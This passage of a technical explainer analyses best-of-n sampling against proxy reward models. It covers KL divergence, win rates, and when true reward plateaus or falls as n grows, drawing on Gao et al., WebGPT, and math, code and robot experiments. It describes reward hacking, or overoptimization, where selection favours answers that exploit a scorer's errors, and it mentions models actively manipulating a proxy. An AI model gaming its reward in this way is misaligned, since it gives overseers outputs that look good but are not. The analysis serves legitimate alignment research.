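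For normal scores the shortfall is much smaller. Tilting moves the whole bell curve upwards without changing its width, and its gain is exactly σ·√(2·KL). The 92% to 94% achieved by best-of-n is therefore also its share of the best possible gain. For exponential scores that share is 71% at n = 10, 76% at n = 100 and 80% at n = 1,000. For power-law scores no tilted distribution exists, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite. The average reward at a given divergence then has no upper limit, because moving a tiny probability onto extremely high-scoring answers adds little divergence and can raise the average by any amount.

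### What the near-optimality theorems assume

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n approaches the tilted distribution under two strong assumptions: the model draws every token independently from the same distribution, and the reward is a sum of fixed contributions from the individual tokens. They set n = exp(m·δ), where m is the answer's length and δ is the divergence budget per token. As m grows, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero.

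Their proof relies on the fact that any distribution within the divergence budget whose average reward is nearly optimal must be close to the optimum, which is the tilted distribution. If its average reward falls short by ε, its divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. They show that the typical mix of tokens in a best-of-n winner approaches the mix under the tilted distribution, so the average rewards per token also converge.

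Neither assumption holds for a real language model, and the required n is impractical for long answers. For a 200-token answer at 0.1 nats per token, n would be about 485 million. Dividing the divergence by the length also hides differences that grow more slowly than the length. For exactly normal scores, the divergence between best-of-n and the tilted distribution with the same KL rises from 0.23 nats at n = 10 to 0.49 at n = 100 and 0.67 at n = 1,000, even though their average rewards stay within 8% of each other. Best-of-n produces a narrower range of scores than the tilted distribution.

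The researchers also ran numerical checks outside the asymptotic setting. With randomly generated base distributions and rewards over more than 1,000 possible answers, the divergence between the two methods stayed below 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten answers, it stayed below 0.5. These results are encouraging for models with many possible answers, but they cover only the kind of reward distribution the random generator produced.

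Mroueh gives a bound for finite n that assumes neither independent tokens nor an additive reward. The reward must lie between −M and M, and n must equal exp(Δ), where Δ is the divergence budget. The divergence of best-of-n from the tilted distribution is then at most

√(2π) · (M/β) · (exp(2M/β) − 1) · exp(−Δ/2)

The bound is at least 8 nats at n = 10 and increases from there, which is far too large to show that the two distributions are close. Its last factor, 1/√n, shrinks as n grows, but β must also shrink for the tilted distribution to reach a divergence of log n, and a smaller β raises the bound. Tilting a reward in this range can't multiply any answer's probability by more than exp(2M/β), so a divergence of log n requires exp(2M/β) to be at least n.

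Mroueh himself calls bounded rewards unrealistic, since most reward models end in a layer whose output has no fixed limits. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also states the near-equivalence only for bounded rewards, with further regularity assumptions. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a more explicit approximation under what it calls strong assumptions, in which best-of-n behaves like a tilted distribution with 1/β close to √(2·log n)/σ. This agrees with the result for normally distributed rewards, where the tilted distribution with the same divergence has 1/β = √(2·KL)/σ.

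### Win rate

The win rate is the probability that the selected answer scores higher than a fresh draw from the base distribution. Unlike the average reward, it doesn't depend on the reward scale. If scores never tie, the win rate of best-of-n is

n/(n+1)

If a fresh draw is added to the original n, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the fresh one beats the original winner with probability 1/(n+1). The winner's win rate is therefore n/(n+1), which is 80% for best-of-4 and 98.5% for best-of-64. This win rate is also the winner's average score rank, because an answer at rank u beats a fraction u of the base distribution.

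Beirami and colleagues prove that n/(n+1) is in general only an upper bound on the win rate. Suppose half the answers pass a test and the rest fail, and a tie counts as half a win. For large n, the selected answer almost always passes. It then beats the failing half and ties with the passing half, so its win rate levels off at 75%. Its average score rank still approaches 1, because no answer scores higher than a pass.

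*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* compares this win rate with the highest one possible at the same divergence. Maximizing the win rate is the same as maximizing the average reward after replacing every score with its rank, so the optimum is again a tilted distribution, with exp(c·u) in place of exp(r/β). The constant c determines both quantities:

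win rate = ((c−1)·eᶜ + 1) / (c·(eᶜ−1))

KL = c · (win rate) − log((eᶜ−1)/c)

Best-of-2 has a win rate of 66.7% and a divergence of 0.19 nats, and the best possible win rate at that divergence is 67.6%. This gap of just under one percentage point is the largest for any n. Best-of-10 has a win rate of 90.91%, and the best possible at its divergence is 90.95%. The result holds for any continuous score distribution without ties, because ranks are uniform under all of them. Unlike the results about average reward, it needs no assumption about the tails. Best-of-n is therefore close to optimal for winning comparisons even when its average reward is well below the optimum.

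These comparisons use the reward model's own scores. In the WebGPT experiment, the reward model would score the best of 64 answers above an ordinary one 98.5% of the time, while people preferred it 68% of the time. Some of that difference comes from noise in human judgements rather than error in the reward model.

### Predicting the gain from a small sample

If the upper tail determines the gain, an operator could estimate that tail from a modest number of scores and predict the result of a much larger n. Li, Qian and Mou (2026) developed a method for this in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*. Their method assumes that scores above some threshold follow a normal curve, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

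The researchers tested the assumption on a problem from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, wrote two partial answers to the problem. For each one, the researchers collected 5,000 completions, scored them with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, and compared the sorted scores with those expected from a fitted normal curve. For the top 20% of scores, R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, was 0.9957 for one partial answer and 0.9989 for the other. For the full distributions, it was 0.9851 and 0.9707. They also plotted the scores for nine more partial answers to randomly chosen AIME 2024 questions and judged by eye that the upper tails looked normal, even where the rest of the distribution was skewed or had several peaks.

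This is reasonable evidence for a normal tail over the sampled range, but R² is a lenient test. Both lists are sorted in increasing order, so even a mediocre fit gets a high R², as the full distributions show. Only about five of the 5,000 scores lie in the top thousandth, so the data contain little information about selection with n far above 1,000. All eleven cases come from one small model, one reward model and one competition, and the tails could look different for open-ended answers.

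Li and colleagues predict the average score of best-of-N from a sample of m scores. They keep the highest tenth and find the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the normal curve whose upper tail has the same average and variance as the kept scores. The predicted average is μ plus σ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws, which is 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000.

Ranking partial answers by their expected best completion instead of their average one can reverse the order. Suppose the scores of two partial answers' completions are normally distributed, the first with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, the second with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first has the higher expected best score with ten draws (1.77 against 1.54), but the second does with a hundred (2.51 against 2.25).

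Li and colleagues support the accuracy of their predictions with a theorem but report no measured prediction error. If the tail is exactly normal, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times √(log N / m), plus a term that becomes negligible for large N. Extrapolating to N = 10,000 instead of N = 100 increases the main term by only about 40%. The theorem doesn't specify the constant, so an operator can't calculate a margin of error from it. It also doesn't apply if the tail stops being normal beyond the sampled range.

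A search method built on these predictions provides some indirect evidence. It samples completions of several partial answers, predicts which partial answer has the most potential, and uses the remaining samples to complete that one. With a budget of 500 samples, it uses only 50 scores per partial answer, so each tail estimate rests on about five scores. Li and colleagues report that it still reached a higher total reward on AIME 2024 than a version that chose by average score, 91.2 against 61.5. However, their reported totals are not fully consistent. For best-of-1,000 with the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same competition, they give 247.1 in one place and 337.9 in another. The totals are also sums of the reward model's scores, so they do not measure how many problems the selected answers solved correctly.

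## What happens to the true reward as n grows?

In the best-known measurement, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The true reward rose quickly over the first few dozen samples, flattened, and then fell while the proxy reward continued to climb. The true reward also fell in some later experiments with other models, including some where a program could check the answers. In other experiments, the average true reward was still rising at the largest n tested.

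### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues used a six-billion-parameter gold reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, its instruction-following model. The answers came from a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations of responses to a wide range of instructions.

To create proxies, they took pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for validation and trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. Each proxy therefore approximated the gold model from a limited number of comparisons, as an ordinary reward model approximates human preferences. However, the gold model's labels contain no noise, while human labellers often disagree.

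The researchers then selected answers by proxy reward and recorded the gold reward of the answers they selected. They shifted the scores so that answers drawn without selection average zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the average for the base distribution.

The smooth curve appears only after averaging over many questions. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", which had a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado, with a gold reward of −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes, with 0.55. The proxy reward rose each time. The gold model scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so it is also an imperfect judge.

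### The fitted curve

For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues describe the average gold reward as

R = d·(α − β·d), where d = √KL

The constant α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this form by experimenting with data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and curves fitted only to the earlier data accurately predicted the new results.

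Because they fixed the form before collecting the new data, this is much better evidence than a good fit to existing points. The extrapolation is still modest, since going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 extends the horizontal axis, d, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16.

The peak lies where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero:

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), R = α²/(4β)

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), which the caption to the plot of maximum gold rewards gives in place of the peak's height. The curve returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is twice its value at the peak and the KL divergence is therefore four times as large. Beyond that point, the selected answers are worse on average than unselected ones.

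Take α = 1 and β = 0.25 as an illustration. The values below follow from the fitted form and the divergence formula.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Sixteen samples achieve 90% of the maximum gain in true reward, and the next 131 add the remaining 10%. Beyond that peak, the true reward declines slowly as n grows. At 1,000 samples, nearly seven times the number at the peak, only 5% of the gain is lost.

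The best n is extremely sensitive to β. Halving β to 0.125 doubles both the peak's height and the d at which it occurs, which quadruples the KL divergence there from 4 nats to 16. The best n then rises from 147 to 24 million, so with a moderately better reward model, the true reward could keep rising over every n that anyone would use.

### What the divergence formula contributes

The formula log n − (n−1)/n comes from probability theory. Gao and colleagues used it to calculate the divergence on the horizontal axis from n, rather than measuring it. The parabola is an empirical description of how gold reward varied with that divergence. Their later data matched the prediction, which confirmed the parabola over a wider range but did not test the divergence formula.

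The divergence doesn't depend on how good the proxy is, so the formula doesn't imply a parabola or even a peak. If gold rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for each prompt, selecting with a perfect proxy would give an almost straight line with a slope of about 1.3. Selecting with a score unrelated to quality would give a flat line at zero.

This separation also protects the result from errors in the formula. If the model sometimes repeats an answer, the true divergence is lower than the axis shows, but the fit would still correctly describe gold reward as a function of n because d is a transformation of n.

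The parabola can't hold for every n, because it falls without limit. If a model has finitely many possible answers, best-of-n with a large enough n returns the highest-scoring one almost every time, so the average true reward levels off near that answer's true reward.

### One pool of answers for every n

Gao and colleagues measured every n up to N from a single pool of N answers, using the estimator that Nakano and colleagues introduced in *WebGPT*.

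Sort the pool by proxy reward, from lowest to highest. The answer in place i wins a group of n if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, its share of all possible groups is

weight of answer i = C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n)

Although the groups overlap, the weighted average of the true rewards is unbiased, because every group is a fair instance of best-of-n.

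The top-scoring answer in a pool of N has weight n/N in the estimate. In a pool of 1,000, that is 1% at n = 10, 10% at n = 100 and 100% at n = 1,000. When n = N, each question contributes only one answer, so the precision depends on the number of questions. Estimates at neighbouring values of n also rely on nearly the same answers. A few unusual top-scoring answers can raise or lower a whole stretch of the curve, so the curve's smoothness is weak evidence that it is accurate.

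The estimator also needs a measure of true reward. Nakano and colleagues used a second "validation" reward model, trained on different comparisons from the model used for selection. They warn that this model would overestimate human preference at large enough n, because selection would eventually overoptimize it too. The synthetic experiment could have a similar problem. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that reward models may be substantially correlated, so their results might not transfer to real human preferences. If the proxy and gold models shared an error, selecting for it would raise both scores, and the measured gold reward would understate the harm.

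### Larger proxies, more data and a larger policy

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy's size while keeping the 1.2-billion-parameter answering model and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. Both α and β changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold reward eroded more slowly, and they gave better gold rewards overall. The trends were regular enough to predict the peak gold reward for a proxy of a given size. The researchers excluded two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters because their accuracy was close to chance and they did not follow the trend.

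The proxy reward was harder to model. It grew roughly linearly with d, but the curve bent slightly, so a straight line fitted poorly. None of the functional forms they tried was satisfactory.

More training data also gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, though the effects on α and β were less regular. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. With 2,000 comparisons, their average validation loss was 0.686, compared with 0.693 for guessing. Four passes over those comparisons reduced it only to 0.684, while 8,000 distinct comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to pass this threshold, but the researchers caution that this contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be specific to this set-up.

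*WebGPT* includes comparable figures for reward models trained on human choices. Nakano and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons increased the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, and doubling its parameters increased it by about 0.4%. These figures are for ordinary pairs of answers, so they don't show how well the models would perform under heavy selection.

To test the effect of policy size, Gao and colleagues selected answers from models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger model wrote better answers to begin with and gained less from selection. They had expected its gold reward to peak sooner, but the gold reward for both models peaked at almost the same divergence. Because they tested only two sizes, this is weak evidence for a general rule.

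### People as judges

The human evidence in *WebGPT* covers only the range of n where true reward is still rising. Nakano and colleagues applied best-of-4, best-of-16 and best-of-64 to their largest model. People preferred its best-of-64 answers to unselected ones 68% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 0.75 points on the reward scale. Even best-of-4 gave a significant improvement, according to OpenAI's post. The validation reward model predicted human preferences well up to n = 64.

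Seeing no fall at these values is consistent with the parabola. With α = 1, the parabola peaks beyond n = 64 if β is below 0.28. In the illustration above, where β is 0.25, the gold reward at n = 64 is 99% of its maximum and still rising.

Nakano and colleagues stopped there to make efficient use of computation. With a fixed amount of computation per question, one can draw many samples from a small model or a few from a large one. They found that a moderate amount of selection usually worked best, and chose best-of-4 for their model with 760 million parameters, best-of-16 for the one with 13 billion and best-of-64 for the one with 175 billion. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the largest system's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. That was better than GPT-3, but WebGPT could also search the web, so the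 comparison doesn't isolate the effect of selection.

In 2023, two groups studied whether an ensemble of reward models is harder to exploit than a single model. Coste and colleagues reported that combining the models' scores conservatively almost eliminated the fall in true reward under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, because the models in an ensemble often share the same errors.

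### Mathematics and code

In school mathematics and programming, a program can check whether the final answer is right, so no gold reward model is needed. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) ran the largest recent test of this kind in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*. They used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems from three mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They scored every answer with highly ranked open reward models and simulated best-of-n 1,000 times at each n.

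The table shows the percentage of selected answers that were correct. Three of the reward models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and the fourth comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The last two columns cover only the cases that Yano and colleagues classify as reward hacking, their term for overoptimization.

| Reward model | All, n = 32 | All, n = 512 | All, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
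|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.7B | 32.6 | 35.5 | 37.3 | 15.8 | 3.7 |
| Skywork 4B | 33.1 | 36.1 | 37.5 | 25.2 | 17.9 |
| Skywork 8B | 33.5 | 37.3 | 39.5 | 15.7 | 4.9 |
| Allen Institute 8B | 31.5 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

Overall accuracy rose with every doubling from 32 to 8,192 samples for all four reward models. The largest n corresponds to about 8 nats. Many of the curves in the synthetic experiment would be expected to peak well before that if β were near 0.25. If the parabola applied here with α = 1, β would have to be below 0.18.

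Accuracy falls sharply in some individual cases, but the overall average hides this. In the hacking cases, accuracy with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model stayed near 16% up to n = 512 and then dropped to 4.9%. The researchers selected these cases for that behaviour, so they can't be used to estimate how common such falls are. At n = 8,192, the highest-scoring of the 10,000 answers is chosen in more than half of the simulated selections, so whether a case counts as a decline depends heavily on whether that one answer happens to be right.

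Even where accuracy rises, best-of-n makes poor use of the extra samples. Yano and colleagues compare it with an ideal selector that returns a correct answer whenever the pool contains one. The ideal selector improves much faster, and the gap often widens as n grows. For some of their combinations of model and benchmark, best-of-n accuracy rises and then falls.

In the GSM8K experiment by Yu and colleagues, by contrast, average accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. The larger study also includes GSM8K, so school mathematics alone doesn't determine whether accuracy eventually falls. That depends on how the particular scorer ranks the highest-scoring right and wrong answers.

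### Robot actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment on simulated robots instead of text in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*. Their base model, π0.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision it proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for safety and progress. The robot followed the highest-scoring sequence for five control steps, and then the process repeated.

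The researchers deliberately introduced errors into the proxy. In one condition, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. In the other two, the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly to commands. An accurate copy of the simulator provided the true score, so the researchers knew the source of every discrepancy.

Across all 60 task settings and the three kinds of verifier error, the share of episodes in which the robot completed its task without breaking a safety rule rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. With a perfect verifier it rose to 49.8%, so the flawed verifiers produced about half of the possible improvement. Their gain of 3.2 percentage points is not much larger than its sampling error of roughly 2 points.

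Some groups of tasks did show a downturn. With the arm that responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and rule violations rose from 10% to 18%. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda and the verifier misjudged positions, completion fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75. These examples are less conclusive than they look, because the first rests on 50 episodes per value of n and the second on ten, and Khattar and colleagues chose them for showing the effect strongly.

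A best-of-75 robot also undergoes far more selection than a language model that picks one answer from 75, because the robot can make 40 such choices in an episode. Each choice has a divergence of up to 3.3 nats, so the divergence over a whole episode can reach about 133 nats. These results therefore shouldn't be plotted at 3.3 nats on the curve for language models.

### Plateaus and repeated turns

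With pass/fail scoring, the true reward can level off without falling. Suppose 10% of a model's programs are correct and pass every test, while another 5% are wrong but also pass. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking returns a correct program 10% of the time at n = 1 and 54% of the time at n = 10. It levels off at 67% because a third of the passing programs are wrong and get the same score as the correct ones. Khattar and colleagues cite a similar result by Stroebl and colleagues, in which wrong programs that passed unit tests limited the benefit of more samples.

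In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible shapes for the true-reward curve: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall. They present a theorem that the curve under best-of-n changes direction at most once if the true reward is bounded and never negative.

The theorem is too broad as stated. If an answer is correct only when its score rank is between 0.5 and 0.9 or above 0.9999, best-of-n returns a correct answer 40% of the time at n = 1, 60% at n = 3, 1% at n = 100 and more than 99.9% at n = 100,000. This true reward meets the theorem's conditions, but its average rises, falls and rises again as n grows. The theorem's conclusion holds if the average true reward changes direction at most once as score rank increases from 0 to 1.

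## Why does the true reward stop rising, or fall?

A proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error, so selecting for high scores favours both good answers and answers with large positive errors. If the error is independent of quality and normally distributed, the true reward of the selected answers keeps rising with n. If very large errors are common enough, the true reward eventually falls back towards the base average. It falls below that average only when the highest scores go disproportionately to bad answers.

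*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides these failures into four types, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret their curves. Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy is noisy, because selecting for high proxy scores favors noise as well as quality. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the proxy tracks quality among ordinary answers but not among extreme ones. Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy responds to a feature that is correlated with quality but does not cause it. Adversarial Goodhart requires a model that actively manipulates the proxy, and Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to do that.

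### Independent error with a normal distribution

Let X be the true reward of a base sample and Z an independent error, so that the proxy reward is X + Z. If both are normal, the average true reward of answers with proxy reward p is

mean(X) + (p − mean(X) − mean(Z)) · Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

The true reward therefore rises by a fixed share of every increase in the proxy reward, and the error rises by the rest. If the true reward X has variance 1 and the error Z has variance 3, that share is one quarter, and the proxy has a standard deviation of 2.

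| n | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

Three quarters of the apparent improvement is error, and a perfect proxy would double the true gain at every n. Even so, the true reward never falls as n grows. Gao and colleagues prove that nearly the same formula holds when X is normal and the error stays within a narrow range. Since their measured gold reward did fall, they conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or another type of Goodhart effect was at work. They attribute only part of the shortfall to regressional Goodhart, namely the difference between the gold reward's initial slope, α, and the proxy reward's steeper slope.

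### Independent error with a heavy tail

Suppose two answers both have a proxy reward of 20, but one has a true reward of 1 and the other 0. The proxy's error is then 19 for the better answer and 20 for the worse one. If errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1, an error of 19 is about 290 million times as likely as one of 20, so a high proxy reward is strong evidence of quality. If errors are exponential with mean 1, an error of 19 is only 2.7 times as likely. If the density of errors of size z falls as 1/z⁴ for large z, it is only 1.23 times as likely, and a high proxy reward is almost no evidence of quality.

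These ratios determine what happens under strong selection. Suppose the true reward is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With exponential errors, the average true reward of answers with a high proxy reward levels off at 1. With the 1/z⁴ errors, it is about 4/p for a large proxy reward p, or 0.4 at p = 10 and 0.2 at p = 20. In this range, answers with a higher proxy reward are worse on average, even though the error is independent of the true reward.

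*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Kwa and Thomas, 2023) gives general conditions for this return to the base average. The error must be subexponential, which means roughly that when a sum of several independent errors is very large, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it. The error must also have a heavy enough tail relative to the true reward that the probability that the error exceeds t, divided by the probability that the true reward exceeds t, grows faster than t. Under those conditions, the average true reward of answers above a score threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error's upper tail is instead lighter than exponential, the average true reward rises without limit, or to the true reward's maximum if there is one. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also proves that whether optimizing a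 measure can harm the goal depends on the tail of the discrepancy between the two.

An independent error can't push the average true reward below the base distribution's, however heavy the error's tail. For an error of any given size, an answer passes the threshold only if its true reward is high enough, and removing the low end of a distribution can't reduce its average. The same argument covers best-of-n, which is equivalent to rejection sampling with a random threshold because its density, n·uⁿ⁻¹, increases with rank u. One reader commenting on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the title because the result is no worse than not optimizing.

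The theorems describe the limit of extreme selection, and behaviour at practical values of n can differ. Suppose the true reward is again standard normal and the scorer is perfect, except that it adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand at random. This error is bounded, so the true reward of the selected answer must eventually rise. Its average is 2.27 at n = 100, but drops to 1.37 at n = 1,000 and 0.89 at n = 3,000, because by then the draws usually include an answer with the bonus, which is selected even if its true reward is low. By n = 10,000 there are usually several such answers, and the scorer selects the one with the highest true reward, so the average is back up to 1.50.

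### Errors that favour bad answers

Kwa and Thomas doubt that error and quality are independent in practice. In their example, a person rates AI-written research plans. More ambitious plans have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate. A reviewer of their post objects more strongly that people choose a proxy because it works in ordinary circumstances, and it may fail completely elsewhere. For example, smiles on human-looking faces usually indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world full of lifeless replicas.

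If the scorer's errors depend on the true reward, selection can do worse than a random draw, even when the errors average zero for both good and bad answers. Suppose half of all answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of −1. The scorer rates every good answer and 90% of the bad ones correctly, but it scores 5% of the bad ones five points too high and another 5% five points too low. Only 2.5% of all answers are bad ones with inflated scores, but they outrank all the others, so selection picks one whenever the sample contains one. The average true reward of the selected answer is 0 at n = 1, 0.71 at n = 5, −0.44 at n = 50, and −0.84 at n = 100.

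A more realistic example of extremal Goodhart involves answer length. Gao and colleagues describe a reward model trained only on data where longer answers are better. It learns to reward length without limit, even where extra text no longer helps. They had seen a related problem in other experiments, where optimized models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

For example, let L be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose L is normally distributed. Let the proxy reward be L and the true reward be L − L²/4. The true reward then rises with length up to two standard deviations above the average and falls after that. Only 2.3% of base samples are past the turning point, and the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is 0.94.

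| n | Average length of the selected answer | Gain in true reward over base |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.11 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.83 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | −0.06 |

The entire gain disappears by n = 60,000, despite the high correlation. The curve has almost exactly the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to their data. With d = √KL, the expression d·(1.50 − 0.48·d) matches every gain in the table to within 0.03. Length grows roughly in proportion to d, so a penalty on the square of length becomes a penalty on d². The match doesn't show that length caused the fall in their experiment, since any feature with the same relation to quality would give the same curve.

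Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β, the coefficient that bends the curve down. Larger reward models have a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness on unfamiliar answers. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and heavy-tailed independent noise could also make gold reward fall. A fall below the base distribution's average gold reward would rule out independent noise as the only cause.

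Their example of causal Goodhart also concerns length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a reward model may learn to score length itself, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. This example fits best-of-n less well than it fits a training method that teaches a model to pad its answers. Best-of-n picks from the base distribution, where a long answer is still more likely than a short one to be informative, as long as the correlation holds at that length.

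### How much selection can amplify an error

Developers usually measure a reward model's error on ordinary samples, and a simple bound limits how much larger the error can be on selected ones. Let e be the proxy reward minus the true reward, and w an answer's density ratio. The average size of the error after selection is the base average of w·|e|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-square values. For best-of-n, the average of w² is n²/(2n−1), as in the calculation of the chi-squared divergence. Therefore

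average |e| after selection ≤ n/√(2n−1) · root-mean-square error on base samples

The factor is 1.5 at n = 4, 2.9 at n = 16, 5.7 at n = 64 and 22 at n = 1,000. For large n it is close to √(n/2). The bound holds regardless of how errors relate to quality.

It is nearly reached when the errors are concentrated at the top of the ranking. If a reward model overrates the top 1% of answers by one point and makes no other mistakes, its root-mean-square error on base samples is 0.1. Best-of-64 returns one of the overrated answers 47% of the time, so its average error is 0.47, which is 4.7 times the error on base samples. Independent normal noise is much less harmful. In the earlier example with Var(Z) = 3, best-of-64 has an average error of 3.5, about twice the root-mean-square error of 1.73.

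The bound also gives the proxy accuracy needed to guarantee an improvement. If proxy rewards are normal with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-64 raises the average proxy reward by 2.34. The inequality, applied to the error's deviations from its mean, then guarantees a gain in true reward if the error's standard deviation is below 0.42. At n = 1,000, the limit is 0.15. The proxy gain grows only as √(log n), while the worst-case error grows as √n, so no fixed accuracy on samples from the base distribution guarantees an improvement at every n.

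### Where the turning point lies

In the length example, the true reward rises with score rank and then falls, and its average has a single peak as n grows. Khalaf and colleagues aim to explain such peaks in general. They assume that scores never tie, write r(u) for the true reward at rank u, and treat n as a continuous number. The slope of the average true reward is then

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + n·log u) · uⁿ⁻¹ du

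The factor 1 + n·log u is negative below rank exp(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 64 the dividing rank is 0.984, so a small increase in n moves probability from the lower 98.4% of the base distribution to the top 1.6%. The average true reward peaks at the n where the gain from ranks above the dividing rank equals the loss from ranks below it. Khalaf and colleagues call this n the hacking threshold.

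Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the average true reward changes direction at most once is too broad, because its proof misapplies a result about how often an average can change sign as its weights shift upwards. That result requires a fixed function of rank, but they apply it to r(u) multiplied by a factor that depends on n. Applied correctly, the result shows that the average true reward can't cross any given level more often than r(u) does. The theorem's conclusion therefore holds when r(u) changes direction at most once.

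Khalaf and colleagues predict which of the four possible shapes the curve will take from the slope of r(u) at the two ends of the ranking. If r(u) is falling at the top, the average true reward must eventually fall as n grows. The slope at the bottom describes values of n near zero, whereas real selection starts at n = 1. Going from one sample to two changes the average true reward by exactly twice the covariance between true reward and rank. An operator can therefore use ordinary samples to tell whether the curve rises at first, but must know the quality of the very highest-scoring answers to predict how it ends.

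The researchers also constructed a case in which the true reward peaks. A small language model wrote 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. The researchers set the proxy reward equal to the true reward for most summaries but reversed the relationship within a top-scoring slice. As n increased, the average true reward rose and then fell. The reversal guaranteed this, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often real reward models behave this way.

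### Correct and wrong answers in the upper tail

For problems with checkable answers, r(u) is the proportion of answers at rank u that are correct. Yano and colleagues analyse this case as a competition between correct and wrong answers. If a model answers correctly with probability p, n draws contain about n·p correct answers and n·(1−p) wrong ones. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer scores above the highest-scoring wrong one.

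Suppose 30% of answers are correct. Correct answers' scores are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while wrong answers' scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5. Among answers that score 2, 61% are correct. This rises to 75% at a score of 4 but drops to 39% at 6 and 11% at 7, because wrong answers' scores vary more and are therefore more often extremely high. Best-of-n accuracy rises from 30% at n = 1 to 71% at n = 10 and 74% at n = 30, then falls to 62% at n = 1,000 and 44% at n = 10,000.

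With normal scores, as n grows, accuracy tends to 0 if the wrong answers have the larger standard deviation and to 1 if the correct answers do. If the standard deviations are equal, accuracy tends to 0 if the wrong answers have the higher mean and to 1 if the correct answers do. If the means are equal too, the scores don't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones, and accuracy stays at p.

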